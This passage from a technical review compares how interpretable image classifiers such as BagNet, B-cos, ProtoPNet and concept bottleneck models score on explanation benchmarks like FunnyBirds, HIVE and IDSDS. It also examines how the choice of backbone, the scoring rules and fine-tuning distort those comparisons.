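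FunnyBirds also suits BagNet. Each species is a combination of parts, so a classifier can identify it by adding up evidence for each part, and BagNet's test accuracy rounds to 100%. Brendel and Bethge point out that such a model would find more evidence for "bicycle" in five loose wheels than in a normal photograph of a bicycle. No FunnyBirds image has loose parts, so the benchmark does not expose this weakness. The correctness test also assumes that a model processes parts separately, which is close to how BagNet works. Hesse and colleagues suggest a similar reason for BagNet's high score.

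Even so, BagNet's correctness is only 0.76, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.52. One likely reason is that removing a wing exposes the body or background behind it, and those pixels also contribute evidence. The logit then falls by the wing's contribution minus that of the newly exposed pixels, while the map shows only the wing's contribution.

### One table, four rankings

The following ranking uses the published scores, before any correction to ProtoPNet's.

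| Networks allowed | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 only | Integrated gradients, 0.81 | Absolute integrated gradients, 0.75 | GradCAM, 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, including modified versions | B-cos, 0.82 | Integrated gradients, 0.81 | X-DNN, 0.79 |
| ResNet-50 where applicable, with BagNet exempt | BagNet, 0.90 | B-cos, 0.82 | Integrated gradients, 0.81 |
| Any network | BagNet, 0.90 | GradCAM on VGG-16, 0.86 | Chefer LRP on ViT-B/16, 0.86 |

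B-cos is ineligible under the strictest rule. It ranks first if modified networks are allowed, and second if BagNet is also allowed. When every network is allowed, B-cos ties for sixth with integrated gradients on ViT-B/16. BagNet ranks first under every rule that allows it.

Hesse and colleagues report that B-cos outperforms competing methods on the same backbone, but its lead over integrated gradients is only 0.01. When they trained networks a second time and repeated two post-hoc methods, the mean score changed by 0.003 to 0.023 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and by up to 0.039 on ViT-B/16. They did not repeat B-cos, but a lead of 0.01 is well within the range of those changes. BagNet's lead of 0.08 over B-cos is larger than any of those changes. BagNet's lead of 0.04 over both Chefer LRP and GradCAM on VGG-16 is less certain, especially over Chefer LRP, which runs on ViT-B/16, the least stable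 of the three networks.

GradCAM's score depends far more on the network. It falls from 0.86 on VGG-16 to 0.69 on ResNet-50, more than four times the largest change between runs. This may be partly because VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a finer grid, which helps with small parts such as eyes. The grid can't be the whole reason, because RISE's score falls almost as much, from 0.78 to 0.62, and its masks don't depend on the network's grid.

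Every post-hoc method that ran on both networks scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, so the benchmark's use of ResNet-50 as the shared backbone puts post-hoc methods at a disadvantage against B-cos. Taking each method's best score on any network favours post-hoc methods instead, because GradCAM has scores on three networks and B-cos has a score on only one. A B-cos version of VGG-16 might also score higher, but FunnyBirds has no result for one.

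The asterisk also leaves out a difference in training. Hesse and colleagues used binary cross-entropy for B-cos, but their general training scheme used a different form of cross-entropy, averaged over the possible species. This matters because Gairola and colleagues found that the loss alone can change localisation scores by tens of points. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained with the B-cos loss would be a better baseline for judging a lead of 0.01. Running integrated gradients on BagNet and on the B-cos network would also help; Böhle and colleagues did the latter on ImageNet.

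### Undefined scores entered as zero

LIME's score of about 0.3 on every network comes mostly from missing values. In this benchmark, LIME marks pixels as important or unimportant without ranking them, so correctness and contrastivity are undefined and appear as zero in the results table. On VGG-16, LIME and GradCAM have the same completeness, 0.91, but LIME's mean score is 0.30 and GradCAM's is 0.86.

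A zero is a harsh score, because a random ranking gets about 0.5 on both measures. If LIME received 0.5 for each, its mean would be 0.64 on VGG-16 and 0.62 on ResNet-50, level with RISE on ResNet-50. Whether LIME deserves 0.5 is debatable, but a correctness score of zero would normally mean that it had ranked the parts backwards, and it has not.

Attention rollout produces the same map for every class, so Hesse and colleagues did not compute its contrastivity and entered zero there too. This zero is easier to defend, since a map that never changes can't show what distinguishes two species. It still lowers the mean considerably, to 0.52, whereas a contrastivity score of 0.5 would give 0.69. Comparing LIME and rollout with other methods on completeness alone avoids the problem.

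### ProtoPNet's score of 0.48

ProtoPNet has the lowest mean of any method with all three scores. Its published correctness of 0.24 corresponds to an average rank correlation of −0.52, so its explanations would have tended to rank the parts backwards. That would be strange for a model that adds up its similarities to get its prediction.

Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found an error in the published code. After they fixed it, the same model's correctness rose from 0.24 to 0.75 and its contrastivity from 0.46 to 0.56. Applying the benchmark's formula to the corrected scores gives a mean of about 0.69, about the same as GradCAM's on the same backbone.

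Opłatek and colleagues also object to the interface function, which replaces each prototype's similarity map with a box filled with the map's highest value. In one of their examples, the box covers nearly the whole bird and gives the eyes an importance of 333, while the similarity map gives them none. Using the similarity maps in the corrected code raises correctness to 0.83 and contrastivity to 0.64, and lowers completeness slightly. The mean becomes about 0.74, which would put ProtoPNet third among methods on the standard ResNet-50.

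ProtoPNet's mean can thus be 0.48, 0.69 or 0.74 without any change to the model. Hesse and colleagues had warned that comparing different explanation types is "not absolutely fair", because there may be no single correct way to write the interface functions. The warning matters less for BagNet, B-cos and integrated gradients because they all produce attribution maps.

Hesse and colleagues also tested whether ProtoPNet's prototypes match parts that a person would consider similar. Of 1,000 patches that the model matched in test images, only 510 touched the same type of part as the prototype. About 26% touched no part that the benchmark can remove, and 18.5% covered four or five parts. If the patches were drawn as boxes, some may look larger than the area that produced the match. But a patch that misses every part is hard to defend as an explanation, because the species are defined by their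 parts.

The backbone matters for ProtoPNet too. Using their own models and an earlier version of the code, Opłatek and colleagues measured correctness of 0.73 on ResNet-50, 0.48 on VGG-19 and 0.49 on DenseNet-169. The order was different for contrastivity, at 0.50, 0.80 and 0.67. They see a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, because ResNet-50 had higher explanation scores on several measures but the lowest accuracy (93%, compared with 96% and 97% for the other two). But the benchmark's formula gives mean scores of about 0.64, 0.65 and 0.60, so VGG-19 has both higher accuracy and a slightly higher mean than ResNet-50.

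### HIVE: a common task without a common model

FunnyBirds scores explanations without having people use them. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods with people on a common task, and each method kept its own network. Its 19 studies each had 50 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most participants had little experience with machine learning.

In the main task, called distinction, participants saw a photograph with explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The table gives the results for CUB-200 photographs that the model had classified correctly. Guessing would score 25%. The networks and their accuracies come from the supplementary material for *HIVE*.

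| Method | Network | Model accuracy | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | ResNet-50 | 81.0 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | BagNet-33 | 74.2 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 79.9 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | the original ProtoTree model | 81.7 | 33.8 |

GradCAM led BagNet by about 26 points, or roughly four standard errors. On ImageNet, it led by 51.2% to 38.4%. The order was reversed on FunnyBirds, where BagNet beat GradCAM on ResNet-50 by 0.21. Since the two maps have almost the same formula, the gaps in both directions probably come more from the networks than from the explanation methods. BagNet's network produces maps that better reflect what matters to the model, but people found it harder to choose between them.

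Participants' answers about wrong predictions help explain GradCAM's success. On bird photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified, they chose the correct class only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. When asked which class the model had predicted, they were right 53.6% of the time. The maps therefore revealed more about which class the model favoured than about which was correct. The four maps shared one colour scale, so the task would be easier with a network whose top class stands out clearly from the next three. Networks can differ in this respect for reasons unrelated to the explanation method.

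The tasks also differed. Participants with ProtoPNet rated how similar each prototype was to its matching patch before choosing a class, and did not see the model's similarity scores. ProtoTree makes up to ten decisions per image, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so participants made only the last two. Their low accuracy is better evidence about those two decisions than about the whole tree. Their ratings of ProtoTree's matches correlated at just 0.06 with the model's similarity scores.

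In a second task, called agreement, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They overtrusted the predictions, accepting most of the wrong ones both with the post-hoc method GradCAM (67.2%) and with the self-explaining models BagNet (57.6%), ProtoPNet (53.6%) and ProtoTree (62.8%).

Kim and colleagues also asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before participants preferred it. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 points more accurate in a low-risk setting, such as identifying birds for education, and 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk setting, such as autonomous driving. In the agreement study of BagNet on birds, the low-risk figure was 6.8 points, so the model would need an accuracy of at least 81.0%, which is the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used for GradCAM. The average participant would therefore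 have been roughly indifferent between BagNet with its explanations and that ResNet-50 without any, although answers varied widely.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) criticises HIVE for relying on fine-grained ratings, hiding the models' similarity scores and showing prototypes as boxes. Its own human study used ResNet-18 as the backbone for all seven methods, which was possible because six were part-prototype models and the seventh, ACE, extracts concepts from an ordinary classifier. The shared backbone makes these methods easier to compare, but the study leaves out BagNet and GradCAM, so it can't show how prototypes compare with either.

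### Later benchmarks and reuse of the scores

Later papers have reused the FunnyBirds scores, sometimes without the notes about backbones. *SIC* (2025) introduces a classifier that explains predictions by similarity to training examples, and compares it with ProtoPNet, BagNet and B-cos. The table's caption gives ResNet50 as the backbone and omits BagNet's exemption and the asterisk for B-cos. *SIC* also repeats ProtoPNet's uncorrected score of 0.24 for correctness. *OMENN* (2024) introduces a post-hoc method and avoids these problems by testing it on the benchmark's own trained VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, so its results are easy to compare with those of other post-hoc methods on the same networks, but not with those of the self-explaining models, which use different networks.

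Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, report a mean score of 0.92 for ProtoFM, a prototype model on a frozen vision foundation model. They note that it beats all 24 combinations in the original benchmark, but its lead over BagNet is 0.02, and its backbone had far more pretraining than the benchmark's ImageNet networks. They also used a different interface function for prototypes, similar to one Opłatek and colleagues proposed. Running integrated gradients or Chefer LRP on the same foundation model with a linear head would show how much of the 0.92 comes from the prototypes. In the paper's comparison with other prototype models, PIP-Net scored zero on contrastivity even though its prototypes were very consistent, so a prototype can match the same part every time and still fail to show what distinguishes two species.

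Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to medicine in *FunnyNodules*. Their software draws abstract lung nodules with six adjustable attributes, such as roundness and edge sharpness, and a known rule turns the attributes into a grade from 1 to 5. They test an ordinary ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, both trained to predict the attributes as well as the grade, along with two prototype models and a concept bottleneck model, which derives the grade from its predicted attributes. FunnyNodules doesn't require models to share a backbone, so it needs no exemption.

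Ranking the models by accuracy is therefore risky. With 500 training images, ResNet-50 predicted the grade to within one step for every test image, while the concept bottleneck model did so for only 49.8%. With 1,800 images, the concept bottleneck model reached 95.2%. Gallée and colleagues did not tune the models extensively and say they did not set out to compare performance. The gap at 500 images could come from the design, the network or the limited tuning.

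A failure that all the models share is easier to interpret. In FunnyNodules, an oval shape raises the grade of a nodule without internal structure and lowers the grade of a nodule with it. All five models learned the first rule but not the second. Because their architectures differ so much, the choice of backbone is unlikely to explain that result.

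## Attribution quality on ImageNet: BagNet and B-cos against ResNet-50

Software draws the birds in FunnyBirds, so researchers can show a network a bird without its beak. They can't redraw ImageNet photographs this way, so to test correctness they usually cover part of the image and measure how the output changes. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse and colleagues developed a version of this test that allows comparisons between networks, and used it to compare BagNet-33 and a B-cos ResNet-50 with post-hoc methods on an ordinary ResNet-50.

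### Why deleting pixels step by step fails across models

The usual test, incremental deletion, removes pixels in order of attribution and tracks the probability of the predicted class. When the highest-ranked pixels are removed first, a faster fall is taken to mean a better explanation. But the size of the fall also depends on the network's calibration. Suppose a network's logit for "dog" is 2 higher than its logit for "cat", and deleting the top pixels leaves it 1 lower. The probability of "dog" falls from 88% to 27%, or by 61 points. A second network whose logits are all twice as large makes the same predictions and ranks the pixels in the same order. Its probability falls from 98% to 12%, or by 86 points, so it gets a better score even though its explanation is no better.

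*Normalized AOPC* (2024) makes the same point about the average fall over all deletion steps. The highest and lowest possible averages differ between models, even when the models share an architecture and differ only in their random seeds. A score of 0.25 could be nearly the best possible for one model and mediocre for another. The paper recommends rescaling scores before comparing models, and treats raw scores as safe only for ranking methods on a single model.

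Networks also react differently to images with missing pixels, which they never saw in training. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, compared a ResNet-18 with two versions trained to withstand noise. They divided each network's accuracy curve by its curve for random deletion, so that a network would not score better just because its accuracy fell when any pixels were missing. The deletion test still conflicted with the reverse test, insertion, which starts from a blank image and adds the top-ranked pixels. GradCAM, which they unusually applied to the first layer, was the only method that did worse than random in deletion and the only one that did better than random in insertion.

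Deletion rankings also depend on the fill, which is the colour or pattern that replaces the deleted pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 attribution methods on one ResNet-50 and found that the order changed greatly with the fill. They proved that it can change even for a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b. Setting input i to zero changes the output by w_i x_i, so Input × Gradient gives the best order, whereas adding random noise changes the output by w_i times the noise, so the plain gradient does. The fills they tested on photographs also involved a trade-off, because those that removed more information produced stranger images.

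An earlier protocol, ROAR, deals with the strangeness of partly deleted images by retraining the network after each round of deletion, which produces a different network for every attribution method. The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class, because a bird-shaped hole still shows that the image contained a bird.

### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse and colleagues divide each photograph into 16 patches in a 4 by 4 grid and delete one patch at a time. Before testing, they fine-tune a pretrained network for 30 epochs, blanking one random patch in half of the training images. Because they choose the patch without regard to what the image contains, the blank area carries no information about the class. They use the same fine-tuned network to test every attribution method.

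For image x with target class t, let A_m be the sum of the attributions in patch m, and let

Δ_m = f_t(x) − f_t(x without patch m)

be the fall in the class's logit when that patch is blank. The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is the average over N test images of the rank correlation r between the two lists:

IDSDS = (1/N) Σ_n r( (A_1, …, A_16), (Δ_1, …, Δ_16) ).

It ranges from −1 to 1, and a random map scores about 0. The following invented example uses four patches and an original logit of 10.

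| Patch | Logit without it | Fall (rank) | Attribution (rank) | Absolute attribution (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6.0 | 4.0 (1) | 3.0 (1) | 3.0 (1) |
| Tail | 9.0 | 1.0 (3) | 1.2 (2) | 1.2 (3) |
| Leash | 11.0 | −1.0 (4) | −2.0 (4) | 2.0 (2) |
| Grass | 8.5 | 1.5 (2) | 0.8 (3) | 0.8 (4) |

With four patches, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 Σd² / 60, where d is the difference between a patch's two ranks. The attribution map swaps the tail and the grass, so Σd² = 2 and the score is 0.8. Doubling every logit would double the change caused by deleting each patch but leave the ranks the same, so the score avoids the calibration problem. Taking absolute values of the attributions moves the leash from last to second, even though deleting it raises the logit, and lowers the score to 0.2. On ImageNet, taking absolute values also lowered the best general method's score, from 0.255 to 0.125.

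The rankings of methods were stable when Hesse and colleagues varied the test. When they fine-tuned and tested with blurred or random patches instead of blank ones, the rankings correlated with the original at 0.96 and 0.99. Using 4 or 64 patches instead of 16 gave correlations of at least 0.9, although most methods scored close to zero with 64 patches. The stability across fills contrasts with the results of Picard and colleagues, probably because the models were fine-tuned on each fill and a single missing patch leaves most of the photograph intact.

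### BagNet scores three times as high as any method on ResNet-50

The table shows the two self-explaining models and some of the methods that Hesse and colleagues tested on ResNet-50. Accuracy is measured on intact ImageNet photographs after fine-tuning.

| Network | Explanation | IDSDS | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Own map | 0.797 | 68.4 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Own map | 0.314 | 75.8 |
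| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients, random start | 0.255 | 76.9 |
| ResNet-50 | GradCAM | 0.236 | 76.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients, blank start | 0.196 | 76.9 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.131 | 76.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Input × Gradient | 0.070 | 76.9 |

The best general attribution method on ResNet-50 is a version of integrated gradients that starts from random pixel values instead of a blank image. BagNet scores 0.542 higher than this method, and B-cos scores 0.059 higher. Hesse and colleagues conclude that intrinsically explainable models outperform standard ones by a large margin, but only BagNet's margin is large.

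B-cos's modest score is consistent with the earlier two-input example, because its map sums exactly to the logit but doesn't necessarily predict the effect of deleting part of the input.

### Why BagNet's map predicts deletions

If s(p) is the class score that BagNet gives to window p, and there are N windows, its logit is the average

f = (1/N) Σ_p s(p).

Blanking a patch changes only the windows that overlap it. Writing s′(p) for a window's new score, the logit falls by

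Δ_m = (1/N) Σ_{p overlapping m} [s(p) − s′(p)].

Suppose first that every window lay wholly inside one patch, with K windows in each. All the windows in a deleted patch would then be identical blanks with the same score b, so

Δ_m = (1/N) Σ_{p in m} s(p) − Kb/N = A_m − Kb/N.

The last term is the same for all 16 patches, so it cannot affect their ranks. The map would rank the patches perfectly, and BagNet would score 1.

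On the usual 224 by 224 image, a patch is 56 pixels wide and a window is 33, so only about 18% of the windows centred in a patch lie entirely inside it. The rest extend into neighbouring patches, and blanking part of a window can change its score in ways the original map does not show. This is probably the main reason for a score of 0.797 instead of 1.

No such constant cancels out on FunnyBirds, where what lies behind a removed part varies, which helps explain BagNet's lower rank correlation there.

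In ResNet-50, blanking one patch can change the features at every position. This is probably the main reason GradCAM scores only 0.236 there, even though its formula is almost the same as that of BagNet's map.

### Whether the test favours BagNet

Like the FunnyBirds correctness test, IDSDS treats parts of an image as if they acted independently, which is nearly true in BagNet. Hesse and colleagues argue that any explanation has to simplify, because only the network itself is an exact account. But one could object that BagNet's high score mostly reflects its architecture.

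The objection is strongest when a network has redundant evidence. Suppose an ordinary network recognises a cat equally well from either of two eyes in different patches. Deleting either eye alone leaves the logit unchanged, so both patches count as unimportant in the test, even though deleting both would lower the logit sharply. A map that highlights both eyes therefore gets a lower score even though it describes the network well. In BagNet, each eye adds its own evidence, so the same map would be correct on both tests.

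This is arguably a real advantage of BagNet, because one list of patch scores comes close to describing every deletion from it, while no single list can do so for the redundant network. Brendel and Bethge show that if several changes to an image lie more than one window width apart, BagNet's logit changes by exactly the sum of their separate effects. In ordinary networks, they masked about a quarter of the image in separated squares and correlated the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, and deeper, more accurate networks showed more. BagNet would therefore probably also do well on a test that deletes several patches together.

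The reply holds for someone choosing a complete system, who benefits from a network that is easy to describe, but it doesn't make the test a fair measure of explanations of ResNet-50. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common tests of correctness, such as deleting the features an explanation selects or keeping only those features, can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of test must be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation. IDSDS suits someone who wants to know which single region affects the prediction most, but is less suitable for finding which regions would be enough for the same prediction.

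Anyone who needs only the effects of single deletions can also measure them directly, in 17 runs of the model. A map made of the 16 measured drops would score exactly 1 on any network, so a correct patch ranking exists for ResNet-50 even when the other methods score low on it.

Some of ResNet-50's low IDSDS probably comes from weak attribution methods rather than from anything about ResNet-50 that makes it hard to explain. Brendel and Bethge masked small squares in photographs and measured the fall in probability on VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. Squares chosen with BagNet's map lowered the probability more than squares chosen by several post-hoc methods applied to the tested networks themselves. The test was incremental and used unfamiliar images, but it compared maps on the same network, so differences in calibration can't explain the result.

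### How much the network changes the score

*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) adds scores for the same methods on the ordinary networks ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, a transformer. It reproduces the published ResNet-50 results for integrated gradients to within 0.003. The paper also introduces a post-hoc method, DECAF, which gradually reveals an image and a copy with one patch deleted, and compares the network's outputs at each stage. The version in the table uses five stages. The last row ranks patches by the size of the measured change in the logit, whether it fell or rose.

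| Explanation | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, blank start | 0.400 | 0.194 | 0.125 |
| Integrated gradients, random start | 0.494 | 0.252 | 0.137 |
| DECAF | 0.640 | 0.361 | 0.089 |
| Size of the measured change | 0.673 | 0.378 | 0.062 |

Integrated gradients with a random start scores 0.24 higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, though neither network is designed to be interpretable. BagNet leads ResNet-50 by 0.54 but VGG-16 by only 0.30, so the choice of black-box network accounts for more than two-fifths of its lead over ResNet-50. BagNet still ranks first, and its lead over ResNet-50 is larger than the 0.36 difference between VGG-16 and ViT-B/16.

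These figures show that one black box can lead another by a few tenths, which readers couldn't learn from a benchmark that reported only BagNet and ResNet-50. The figures don't measure the effect of BagNet's own architecture, because no ordinary version of BagNet exists.

B-cos's lead is less secure. It scores 0.314, while DECAF scores 0.361 on an ordinary ResNet-50. DECAF has an advantage because it queries the same deletions that the test uses. KernelSHAP has a similar advantage because it estimates Shapley values by deleting the same patches in combination, so Lei You lists it separately. It averages 0.447 over the three networks, compared with 0.295 for integrated gradients with a random start. Still, B-cos's published lead over post-hoc methods depends on which methods the benchmark includes.

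The last row helps explain why the networks differ. Its values would all be 1 if deleting a patch never raised the logit. The value of 0.673 on VGG-16 suggests that most large changes there are decreases in the logit. On ViT-B/16, the value is close to zero, so a method must distinguish increases from decreases to do well. Integrated gradients can give negative scores, and they beat both DECAF and the size of the measured change on this network.

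Hesse and colleagues also varied one feature of the network at a time. Scores fell with depth in VGG networks as well as ResNets. A wider ResNet-50 scored lower with almost all methods. Removing the batch normalisation layers from ResNet-50 raised the score of every method they examined, and removing the remaining biases raised almost all of these scores further. Removing normalisation may help because its layers also contain biases, or because rescaling itself causes problems.

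These results suggest that a ResNet-50 without biases would be a better baseline for B-cos. Like the modified ResNet-50, a B-cos ResNet-50 has no biases, so some of its lead of 0.059 may come from that alone. The benchmark includes such a baseline, also without batch normalisation, but shows its scores only in a plot. Its accuracy after fine-tuning is 73.3%, compared with 75.8% for B-cos. If this baseline's best post-hoc score is close to 0.314, the advantage of B-cos would be higher accuracy rather than more correct maps. Running integrated gradients on the B-cos network would also help.

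BagNet shares all these features with ResNet-50, so they cannot explain its lead. The most plausible cause is BagNet's small windows, which also make it self-explaining.

### Score against accuracy

Hesse and colleagues plotted each network's best IDSDS against its ImageNet accuracy and found that more accurate networks tended to score lower. They call this the first large-scale empirical confirmation of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Adding layers lowered the score more for a given gain in accuracy than widening the network did.

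The table compares three networks with ResNet-50, using integrated gradients with a random baseline for the black-box networks. The self-explaining models follow roughly the same pattern as an older black-box network.

| Network | Accuracy lost (points) | IDSDS gained | Gain per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 1.1 | 0.059 | 0.05 |
| VGG-16 | 4.9 | 0.239 | 0.05 |
| BagNet-33 | 8.5 | 0.542 | 0.06 |

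By this rough measure, replacing ResNet-50 with a self-explaining model gains about as much correctness per point of accuracy lost as replacing it with VGG-16. BagNet does slightly better, and its score is far higher than integrated gradients achieve on any ordinary network. The rate for B-cos is uncertain because B-cos differs only slightly from ResNet-50 in both correctness and accuracy. The rate for VGG-16 may be too low, since Hesse and colleagues found that GradCAM and its variant XGrad-CAM tended to be the best methods on networks with high scores.

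The plot shows an association across a small set of networks that differ in many ways, so it can't show that higher accuracy causes lower scores. The slope also depends on the methods tested. DECAF would make it steeper, because it raises the scores of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 but does worse than integrated gradients on ViT-B/16. Measuring all 16 falls directly would make it flat, with every network at 1. The plot is best read as evidence that common attribution methods work less well on more accurate networks. It doesn't show that an accurate network must lack a correct explanation, and it doesn't cover the tabular problems that Rudin's argument mostly relies on.

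### Fine-tuning affects the models unequally

Nielsen and colleagues object to tests that retrain a network, because the explanation then concerns a different model. Hesse and colleagues checked how much their fine-tuning changed two of the ordinary networks. It changed ResNet-50's probability for the target class by 0.049 on average, while ResNet-50 and VGG-16 differed by 0.133 on average. GradCAM maps from before and after fine-tuning also differed much less than maps from the two networks. These checks did not cover BagNet or B-cos, and the accuracies below suggest that fine-tuning affected them differently. The last two columns show accuracy when the researchers deleted whichever patch did the most damage.

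| Network | Intact, before | Intact, after | Worst patch deleted, before | Worst patch deleted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 41.9 | 54.0 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 75.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 |
| BagNet-33 | 64.2 | 68.4 | 47.4 | 55.2 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 36.4 | 46.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 57.9 | 64.6 |

BagNet gained 4.2 points on intact photographs, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50. The released BagNet had probably not reached the accuracy that its architecture allows, and 30 more epochs of training brought it closer. Its deficit to ResNet-50 shrank from 11.9 points to 8.5, so more than a quarter of the original deficit came from training rather than from BagNet's design. Further training might reduce the deficit again. The score of 0.797 is for the improved BagNet, and the benchmark has no score for the released one.

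Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs with the worst patch deleted by 12.0 points, but raised that of B-cos by only 4.1, even though Hesse and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for B-cos. After fine-tuning, deleting the worst patch still lowers B-cos's accuracy by 38 points, compared with 23 for ResNet-50 and 13 for BagNet. B-cos may rely more heavily on a single region, in which case the loss reflects missing information, or it may have adapted less well to blank patches than the others. A blank patch may also be a different input for B-cos than for ResNet-50, because B-cos encodes colour in six channels. For an ordinary network with normalised inputs, a patch of zeros is the average colour of the training images.

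If B-cos had not fully adapted, some of its measured falls would be reactions to an unfamiliar kind of image, which could make its score too high or too low relative to the others. On ResNet-50, GradCAM scored 0.342 without fine-tuning and 0.236 with it, while integrated gradients with a random start barely changed, from 0.261 to 0.255. Fine-tuning reversed the order of those two methods and changed GradCAM's score by more than B-cos's lead. Fine-tuning each network until its accuracy on deleted-patch images stopped rising would treat the models more equally than giving each one 30 epochs.

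## Concept bottleneck models: a shared backbone and a second model that supplies concepts

A concept bottleneck model can use almost any backbone, so the shared-backbone rule applies to it too. Its backbone predicts named concepts, such as "red wing" or "curved beak", and a simple head predicts the class from the concept scores alone. Early versions learned the concepts from human annotations, while many recent ones learn them from a second pretrained model. A bottleneck model and its baseline can therefore have the same backbone but learn from very different amounts of information.

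### The original comparison on birds and knees

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned standard networks into bottleneck models by giving one layer exactly one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept. They trained the two parts of the model in three ways. Independent training fits the head to the true concepts, and sequential training fits it to the concepts that the backbone predicts. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

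task loss + λ × concept loss.

A small λ lets the concept scores drift away from the named concepts towards whatever helps the final prediction.

The experiments on the bird photographs of CUB-200 used 112 concepts, an Inception-v3 convolutional network and a linear head. The experiments on knee X-rays used ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, as concepts, with a ResNet-18 and a small three-layer head that predicted arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3. The knee column gives the root mean square error, so lower is better.

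| Model | Birds, accuracy (%) | Knees, error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 76.0 | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 75.7 | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1 | 0.418 |
| Standard, with a layer of the same width | 82.5 | 0.441 |
| Standard, without that layer | 82.7 | 0.443 |
| Multitask | 83.8 | 0.425 |

The joint bottleneck trails the first standard model by 2.4 points on birds but has a lower error on knees. That standard model has a layer as narrow as the bottleneck, without the concept loss, so the table separates the effect of the narrow layer from the effect of tying it to concepts. On birds,

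80.1 − 82.7 = (82.5 − 82.7) + (80.1 − 82.5) = −0.2 − 2.4 = −2.6.

Nearly all the lost accuracy comes from the concepts.

The multitask model is an ordinary network that also learns to predict the concepts but does not use those predictions to choose the class. It is the only baseline that learns from the same annotations as the bottleneck models. Against this baseline, the joint model's deficit on birds grows to 3.7 points, and its lead on knees shrinks from 0.023 to 0.007, which is within the variation between random seeds. More than two-thirds of the joint model's apparent advantage on knees therefore came from the extra labels.

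Unlike the multitask model, a bottleneck model lets a user correct a concept and see the prediction change. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted findings with their true values, the error on the knee task fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They also tested the models on birds, pasting each species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. The joint bottleneck model got 51.8% of the birds right and the standard model 37.3%. They call this a toy experiment, and they report no multitask baseline for it, so the concept labels alone might explain some of the lead.

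The choice of backbone can matter as much as the bottleneck. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), a concept model scored 70.8% on CUB-200 with Inception and 68.3% with ResNet-18, although both versions predicted the concepts about equally well. This 2.5-point difference is about as large as the gap between Koh and colleagues' joint and standard models.

Even when models share a backbone, the reported accuracy may come from a part of the model that doesn't use concepts. In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) compared their own design with a concept bottleneck on ResNet-18. Their design scored 85.7% on a set of animal photographs, and the bottleneck scored 81.6%. But the 85.7% comes from an ordinary classifier on the backbone, while the concepts feed a separate classifier that learns to agree with it.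 The 4.1-point gap is therefore between a prediction that bypasses the concepts and one that depends on them.

### Concepts from a second model

Few datasets have concept labels, and collecting them is expensive. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) avoids annotating the whole training set by representing each concept as a direction in the features of a trained backbone. The directions can come from a separate set of labelled examples or from CLIP's text encoder. CLIP encodes images and text in the same space, so the encoded phrase "red wing" can serve as the direction for that concept. The model projects an image's features onto all the directions and passes the results to a simple head.

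*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) introduced a version that works with other backbones. The language model GPT-3 lists visual attributes for each class, and CLIP scores how well each training image matches each attribute. A linear layer then learns to reproduce those scores from the backbone's features, and a sparse head, with mostly zero weights, predicts the class. After training, the model runs without CLIP.

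*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaced CLIP with Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around objects described in words. It counts an attribute as present in a training image if the detector finds it with enough confidence, and drops attributes the detector never finds.

A label-free model and its black-box baseline can both use ResNet-18, but only the label-free model also learns from CLIP, which was trained on a very large collection of captioned images. Sharing a backbone does not control for CLIP's contribution. How much CLIP can raise accuracy depends on which parts of the model are trained. If the backbone is frozen and the concept layer and head are both linear, the model is still a linear classifier on the same features the baseline uses, so CLIP can only guide training towards a better linear classifier. If training also updates the backbone, CLIP can improve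 the features themselves. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary network that also learns to predict CLIP's concept scores, like Koh and colleagues' multitask model.

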